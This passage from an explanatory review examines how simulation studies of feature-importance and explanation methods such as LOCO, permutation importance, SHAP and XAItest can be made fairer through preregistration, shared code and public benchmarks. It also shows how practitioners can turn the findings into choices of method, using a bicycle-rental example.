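A preregistered protocol lets readers see which scenarios, competitors and scores the researchers had planned. It would have exposed all three steps that made AINET look good. Preregistration takes extra work and leaves researchers somewhat less free to deal with problems they didn't foresee. Pawel and colleagues recommend running a pilot first and publishing dated amendments. Researchers can also hide the methods' names until they have settled the analysis.

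Preregistration is easier to cheat in a simulation than in a clinical trial. A researcher can run the whole study in private, find a design that gives the desired result and only then register it. Pawel and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody knows whether protocols will help simulation studies as much as they have helped other fields.

Shared code lets other people find errors and try new scenarios. Nießl and colleagues had trouble finding papers for their experiment with rival designs, because most candidates lacked usable code for reproducing the results. In one of the papers they used, the code calculated a score incorrectly. The mistake had favored the competing methods, so correcting it made the new method look better. But code for the published scenarios doesn't include any that the researchers ran and left out. Large simulations can take weeks to repeat, so researchers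 need to share their intermediate results too.

### Public platforms

A platform can fix the tests before anyone submits a method. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype. Users download training data and a trained network, then submit the code of an explanation method. The platform runs the code on held-out test images, compares the heatmaps with the known relevant regions using the three scores from XAI-TRIS, and posts the results on a public leaderboard. Clark and colleagues planned to host it at Germany's national metrology institute, which would have to maintain the servers and protect them from malicious code.

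EXACT gives every method the same data, networks and scores, so a method's inventor can't drop a strong competitor or choose a convenient background. But it scores them all against one definition of the right answer. Crediting a suppressor variable counts as an error, even though Clark and colleagues accept that the networks use suppressors. A method that described such a network accurately could therefore rank low.

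Hiding the test images also offers limited protection. In three of the four XAI-TRIS problems, the shapes never move, and the right answer is the same for every image. A program that ignored the network and always highlighted the shapes' fixed positions could get a perfect score. Someone who read the code would notice, but a subtler adaptation to the tests would be harder to spot.

*Compare-xAI* (Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues) also offers a public benchmark that combines functional tests from different sources. For statistical methods more generally, *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) proposes benchmarks that keep growing. Some researchers would contribute methods, others scenarios, and everyone could reuse the stored results. This would make it harder to fit a method to a fixed set of tests.

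Their prototype covers methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly positive results. One newer method did well on two sets of scenarios but behaved erratically on two others. Its inventors could have missed this if they had tested it only on the first two. Such a benchmark needs long-term maintenance, and people can still distort the overall ranking, for instance by adding many similar scenarios.

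### The case for changing a simulation

Strict rules could also get in the way of useful research. Researchers often learn how a method behaves by changing the simulation after seeing the results. They may lower the correlation to see whether it caused a method to fail, or add noise to find out when a successful method starts to fail. Pawel and colleagues agree that such changes can be legitimate, and think they become a problem mainly when researchers report only the results they hoped for.

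For example, an honest report of all the AINET scenarios would have shown that AINET and the elastic net performed about equally well throughout, and that AINET beat logistic regression when few features mattered and events were scarce. That would have been correct and possibly useful, but not a reason to adopt AINET.

*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) adds a practical reason to explore first, arguing that researchers who have just invented a method usually know too little about it to plan a confirmatory study. It recommends treating the evaluation in a method's original paper as provisional. Reporting every change may take hundreds of extra results, but these can go in an online supplement with a dated record of what the researchers changed and why.

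Even with a full record, the last version of the simulation may be an unfair test, because the researchers could have adjusted the method to suit it. Nießl and colleagues suggest testing the finished method on a different design, preferably one from an earlier study by other people. They expect the results to be slightly worse but more realistic.

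## Turning findings into advice on which method to use

Ewald and colleagues cite a study in which practitioners from industry and science had to choose between explanation methods and give their reasons. They mostly relied on superficial criteria, such as a method's publication year or whether its output matched their intuition. Simulation results are a better basis for choosing, but practitioners need them in a form they can look up, because someone who has to explain a model soon won't read dozens of studies first.

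### What a catalogue entry should record

One option is a catalogue with an entry for each method. Each entry would record the method's settings and target quantity, the scenarios and models it has been tested on, its error rates with their uncertainty, its known failures, and the conditions not yet tested. The settings should name the software, because packages can give different results for the same method, as Burk and colleagues found with marginal SAGE.

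The table below shows an example entry for LOCO. Most of it comes from the study by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen. The warning about false positives comes from *AICO* (2025), a paper on significance tests for features, in which LOCO flagged irrelevant features substantially more often than rival tests. *AICO* suggests this happens because small differences between LOCO's two fitted models don't fully cancel out.

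| Field | Illustrative entry for LOCO |
|---|---|
| Method and settings | Remove one feature, refit, and compare squared errors on 2,000 fresh rows. Tune the model once with all features and reuse those settings. |
| Target quantity | The accuracy that the best possible model would lose without the feature |
| Scenarios tested | 48, with 200 or 1,000 rows, 10 or 50 features, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and four functions; 50 repetitions each |
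| Models | Two tabular foundation models, three kinds of boosted trees, and an elastic net |
| Finding relevant features (F1) | Foundation models and boosted trees: about 0.94–0.99 for linear and threshold functions, 0.79–0.83 for pure interactions. Elastic net: 0.37 for pure interactions. |
| Ranking features, pure interactions (rank correlation) | Foundation models: 0.73–0.75. Boosted trees: 0.65–0.71. |
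| Monte Carlo error of the rank correlation | Typically 0.003 in a scenario, at most 0.13 |
| Known failures | Two near-copies of a useful feature both score close to zero. Tests flag too many irrelevant features. |
| Untested in the main study | Categorical features, missing values, larger datasets, uneven noise, and retuning after each removal |

An F1 score of 0.8 here means about one pick in five was wrong. The entry should mark these scores as optimistic, because the researchers told each method how many features to pick.

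The averages also hide the result from the interaction-only scenario described earlier, in which boosted trees beat the foundation models at finding the relevant features. The averages would mislead a user with similar data, so a catalogue should link to the results for each scenario.

Even a detailed entry won't cover every dataset. A dataset with 400 rows and 30 features, half of them categorical, matches none of the 48 scenarios. Testing three levels of the share of categorical features would triple the number of scenarios to 144. Most users will therefore have to guess from the nearest scenarios, and listing the untested conditions in the entry at least makes this clear to them.

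### Rules of thumb

Short rules are easier to use than a catalogue. Ayad and colleagues end their study of tree models with three of them:

- Avoid LIME and local surrogates if the data contain irrelevant features.
- Avoid Tree Interpreter if the data are very noisy.
- Choose a faster version of SHAP, such as TreeSHAP, because the versions give very similar explanations.

Users can apply the rule about irrelevant features only if they know whether their data contains any, which is often what they hope to learn from the explanation. The rule may also be too broad. In Katakam's linear task, 15 of the 20 features were irrelevant, and LIME still came a close second.

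Noise is just as hard to observe. In one dataset that Ayad and colleagues generated, the two features determined the label exactly, with no noise. Their random forest was still only 85% accurate, probably because they had limited its trees to two levels. A user seeing this could easily have blamed the 15% error on noise and ruled out Tree Interpreter unnecessarily.

The advice about SHAP conflicts with some of the paper's own results. Ayad and colleagues measured the average distance between each method's explanations and those of the other methods. On three of their four real datasets, the three versions of SHAP had identical distances. On the fourth, a cervical cancer dataset with 35 features, the distances were 1.44, 0.87 and 0.36. If the three versions had given nearly the same explanations, these distances would have been nearly the same.

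These rules are based largely on 24 artificial datasets with two features each, a limit that Ayad and colleagues acknowledge. They are reasonable first guesses for small tree models but are mostly untested on datasets with dozens of correlated features.

### Starting from the question

The guide by Ewald and colleagues instead starts from what the user wants to know. Suppose a doctor has measured several biomarkers (substances in the blood, for example) and wants to relate them to a disease. She might ask whether a biomarker is associated with the disease on its own, whether it adds information to all the other biomarkers, or whether it adds information to a particular group of them, such as those her clinic already measures. These questions can have different answers, and Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can answer more than one of them.

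For each question, the guide gives the scores that can answer it and the assumptions they need. These are the main ones:

| Question | Score | What must be true for a non-zero score to mean "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feature associated with the target by itself? | Permutation importance | Among cases with the same target value, the feature is independent of the other features |
| | Accuracy of a model that uses only this feature | The model is the best possible |
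| Does it add information to all the others? | Conditional permutation importance | No further assumption, if the conditional draws are correct |
| | LOCO | Both models are the best possible |
| Does it add information to a chosen group? | Relative importance | Among cases with the same target value and the same values for the group, the feature is independent of the features outside the group |
| | Models of the group with and without the feature | Both models are the best possible |

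SAGE values are harder to interpret. If the model is the best possible, a non-zero conditional SAGE value means that the feature adds information to some set of other features, possibly the empty set, but the value doesn't identify that set. Ewald and colleagues say they can't give clear guidance on marginal SAGE values.

A feature can score zero and still affect the outcome. With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome, so a feature that affects only the spread of the outcomes scores zero. For example, roadworks might make a bus less punctual without changing its average arrival time. A model that predicts the average would ignore the roadworks, so all these scores would be zero. Cross-entropy loss can detect such effects because it evaluates the whole predicted distribution. With that loss and the best possible model, a zero does mean that the feature lacks the association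 that the score tests for, although permutation and relative importance also need certain features to be independent.

Based on the guide, someone who wants to know whether a feature is associated with the target by itself can fit a model to that feature alone, which takes little computation. An ordinary statistical test of association may be enough. Permutation importance is a poor choice for this question because its independence assumption is usually unrealistic. Ewald and colleagues suggest conditional permutation importance or LOCO for finding out what a feature adds to all the others, but they say it is unclear which works better in practice. They also advise computing the scores on test data, because pure noise can look important on the training data.

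Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match each quantity to the decisions it can inform. A feature's value by itself is useful for screening, or for finding a cheap substitute when the full set of measurements isn't available. Its added value is useful for deciding whether to pay for another measurement. Shapley shares are useful when several correlated measurements capture the same thing and the user wants to divide the credit among them.

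*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) contradicts the guide's advice on permutation importance. It reports a simulation in which the method correctly gave an unimportant feature a score of zero, and concludes that the method is suitable for testing whether a feature adds information to the others. Both views can be right, depending on the model. In the earlier example worked by hand, permutation importance gave the redundant feature a score of zero for one model but not for the other. The test therefore works if the model ignores every feature that adds nothing, which a user can't easily check.

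A yes-or-no answer can also hide how much a feature matters. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, $X_4$ and $X_5$ both, strictly speaking, add information to all the other features, though the paper says only $X_5$ does. $X_4$ adds information because its stand-in, $X_3$, is only a noisy copy. With ideal models, LOCO would give about 2.01 to $X_5$ and 0.02 to $X_4$. On a chart scaled to the largest score, 0.02 looks like zero, yet removing $X_4$ would triple the model's error, from 0.01 to 0.03.

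### The bicycle rentals, step by step

Ewald and colleagues use their guide to interpret the conflicting rankings from the bicycle data. In their example, a data scientist has 731 days of data with 12 features, and a random forest with default settings that explains 90% of the variance in the test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both put temperature and season among the six most important features but order the features differently. The data scientist wants to know which feature is the most important.

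She first has to decide whether "important" means how much a feature adds beyond all the others (LOCO) or how much this forest relies on it (permutation importance). Permutation importance can't reliably show her whether a feature is associated with rentals, because temperature and season are related even among days with the same number of rentals.

The overlap between features can also explain why the rankings differ. Shuffling the temperatures creates hot days in January, and the forest may predict badly on them. A new forest trained without temperature can use the season and the month instead, so it loses less accuracy.

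Ewald and colleagues conclude from the LOCO scores that at least six features add information to the others: weather conditions, season, temperature, month, wind speed and day of the week. Their introduction also puts humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 in LOCO's top six, so the exact list is uncertain. They also say that the features ranked highest by permutation importance tend to share information with others, or may not be associated with rentals at all.

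Their conclusion about LOCO can't be right for all six features. The number of days since the start of 2011 identifies the date, which determines the month, the season and the day of the week. With that number in the model, the other three features can't add any information, and the best possible model would predict just as well without them. The forest predicts worse without the weekday column, because it would need a new split for almost every day to work out the weekday from a running count of days. LOCO's score for that column therefore measures how convenient the column is for the forest.

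The conclusion is more plausible for temperature, wind speed and the weather conditions, which the date doesn't determine exactly. But the scores are estimates, and given the false positives in *AICO*, a small positive score isn't enough to support it. The data scientist should repeat the analysis with new splits of the data, compute an interval for each score, and correct for testing 12 features.

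She can then fit a model to a single feature to see whether it is associated with rentals by itself. To see how much the calendar matters, she can remove all the calendar features together and refit, since removing them one at a time lets the others make up for the missing one. She may find that no single feature should be called the most important.

The guide has helped her understand what the scores mean, but it relies on assumptions she can't confirm, especially that her models are the best possible. It also doesn't cover how often LOCO gives wrong answers with a default forest and 731 days of data.

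### A simulation that resembles the user's data

She can estimate that error rate with a small simulation of her own. Wilming and colleagues argue that such simulations should become common practice, because the harm done by suppressor variables and other features of the data probably varies by field. They recommend using realistic data that comes from the user's own field and has a known right answer.

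Suppose the rental company wants to know whether it can stop paying for wind-speed data. The data scientist could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the target quantity. Here it is what wind speed adds to the other features, so LOCO and conditional permutation importance are the candidates.
2. Keep the real table of features, which preserves their correlations and odd values, and set aside the test days. If she wants to resample days, she should do so after this split, because otherwise copies of the same day could end up in both the training and the test data.
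3. Write several rules for generating artificial rental numbers. In one, wind has a steady effect. In another, it matters only on cold days. In a third, it has no effect at all.
4. Add noise until the forest explains about 90% of the variance, as it did with the real rentals.
5. Run both methods with the software and settings she plans to use, then repeat this many times with fresh noise.
6. Count how often each method misses a real effect of wind and how often it reports one that isn't there. Choose a method before looking at its result for the real rentals.

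This doesn't have to take long. Testing one feature with LOCO requires fitting only two forests per repetition. Running 500 repetitions of each rule would require 3,000 forests, which would take 50 minutes at one second each. A false-positive rate of 5% would have a Monte Carlo error of about one percentage point.

The simulation covers a combination of sample size, correlations and model that perhaps no published study has tested. Its weak point is the rules that generate the rentals, because nobody knows the real rule. If she fitted a forest to the real rentals and used its predictions as the rule, the simulated data would be unusually easy for a forest to learn. She also can't include influences she doesn't know about, such as a festival missing from the data. Simulations usually have these limits, and using her own features doesn't remove them.

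She can still check whether her choice depends on the unknown rule. If one method does better under every plausible rule, she doesn't need to know which rule is true. But suppose she tries three rules in which wind matters, and method A misses the effect 5% of the time under two of them and 60% under the third, while method B misses it 25% of the time under each. Method A has a slightly lower average miss rate, at 23%, but method B is the safer choice if the third rule is plausible and a miss would have serious consequences.

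### Using an artificial feature as a threshold

Importance scores rank features but don't give a cutoff between signal and noise. *XAItest*, a software package for biomedical research by Fievet and Hergalant, addresses this by adding an artificial feature to the user's data. It generates the feature so that its p-value is close to a chosen level, such as 0.05, using a t-test if the target is a class and a correlation test if it is a number. The user trains the model on both the real and artificial features, and counts every real feature that scores higher than the artificial one as significant.

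The first example in Fievet's tutorial for *XAItest* uses a simulated dataset in which two features differ between the classes in their average and a third differs only in its spread. A decision tree gave these three features importance scores of 33.7, 22.1 and 12.7. An artificial feature with a p-value of about 0.001 scored 6.5, and the highest-scoring noise feature scored 5.7. All three real signals therefore scored above the artificial feature, including the difference in spread, which a t-test corrected for multiple tests had missed.

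Later examples in the tutorial are less reassuring, because some noise features scored higher than the artificial feature and so passed the test. In one example, a single feature carries the signal and ten are noise. The random forest gave the signal a score of 22.1 and the artificial feature 3.86, but two noise features scored 4.31 and 3.88. With LIME, at least four noise features passed. In an example with a numerical target, SHAP gave 0.030 to the artificial feature and 0.092 to a noise feature.

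The problem arises partly because the threshold comes from one random column in one trained model. Another column with the same p-value could get quite a different score. The t-test also compares only averages, whereas a forest can use any accidental pattern. So a threshold built from a p-value of 0.05 doesn't guarantee that only 5% of noise features will pass. A user could generate the artificial column many times to see how much the threshold varies, and count how often noise features pass in a simulation like the one for the bicycle data.

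PIMP, an older method, estimates the role of chance more directly. It shuffles the target, retrains the model and records the importance scores, repeating this many times to see how high a feature can score by luck. A conference poster by Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025), also titled *XAItest*, points out that their approach needs only one trained model. It recommends combining the artificial feature with a decision tree and impurity importance. Training only one model saves a lot of computation, but the examples suggest that doing so has a drawback.

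However, PIMP needs enough shuffles to be useful. The tutorial demonstrates it with 20, which makes the lowest possible p-value 1/21, or about 0.048. The three real signals and one noise feature all got this value, and a correction for testing 13 features raised it to 0.62. Reaching 0.05 after that correction would take at least 259 shuffles, more than the minimum of 100 that the tutorial recommends.

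PIMP shuffles the target, which breaks its link with every feature at once, so the test shows only whether a feature's score is higher than it would be if no feature were informative. A feature that is merely correlated with an informative one can pass without adding any information of its own. A user deciding whether to stop paying for a measurement would still need LOCO or conditional permutation importance.
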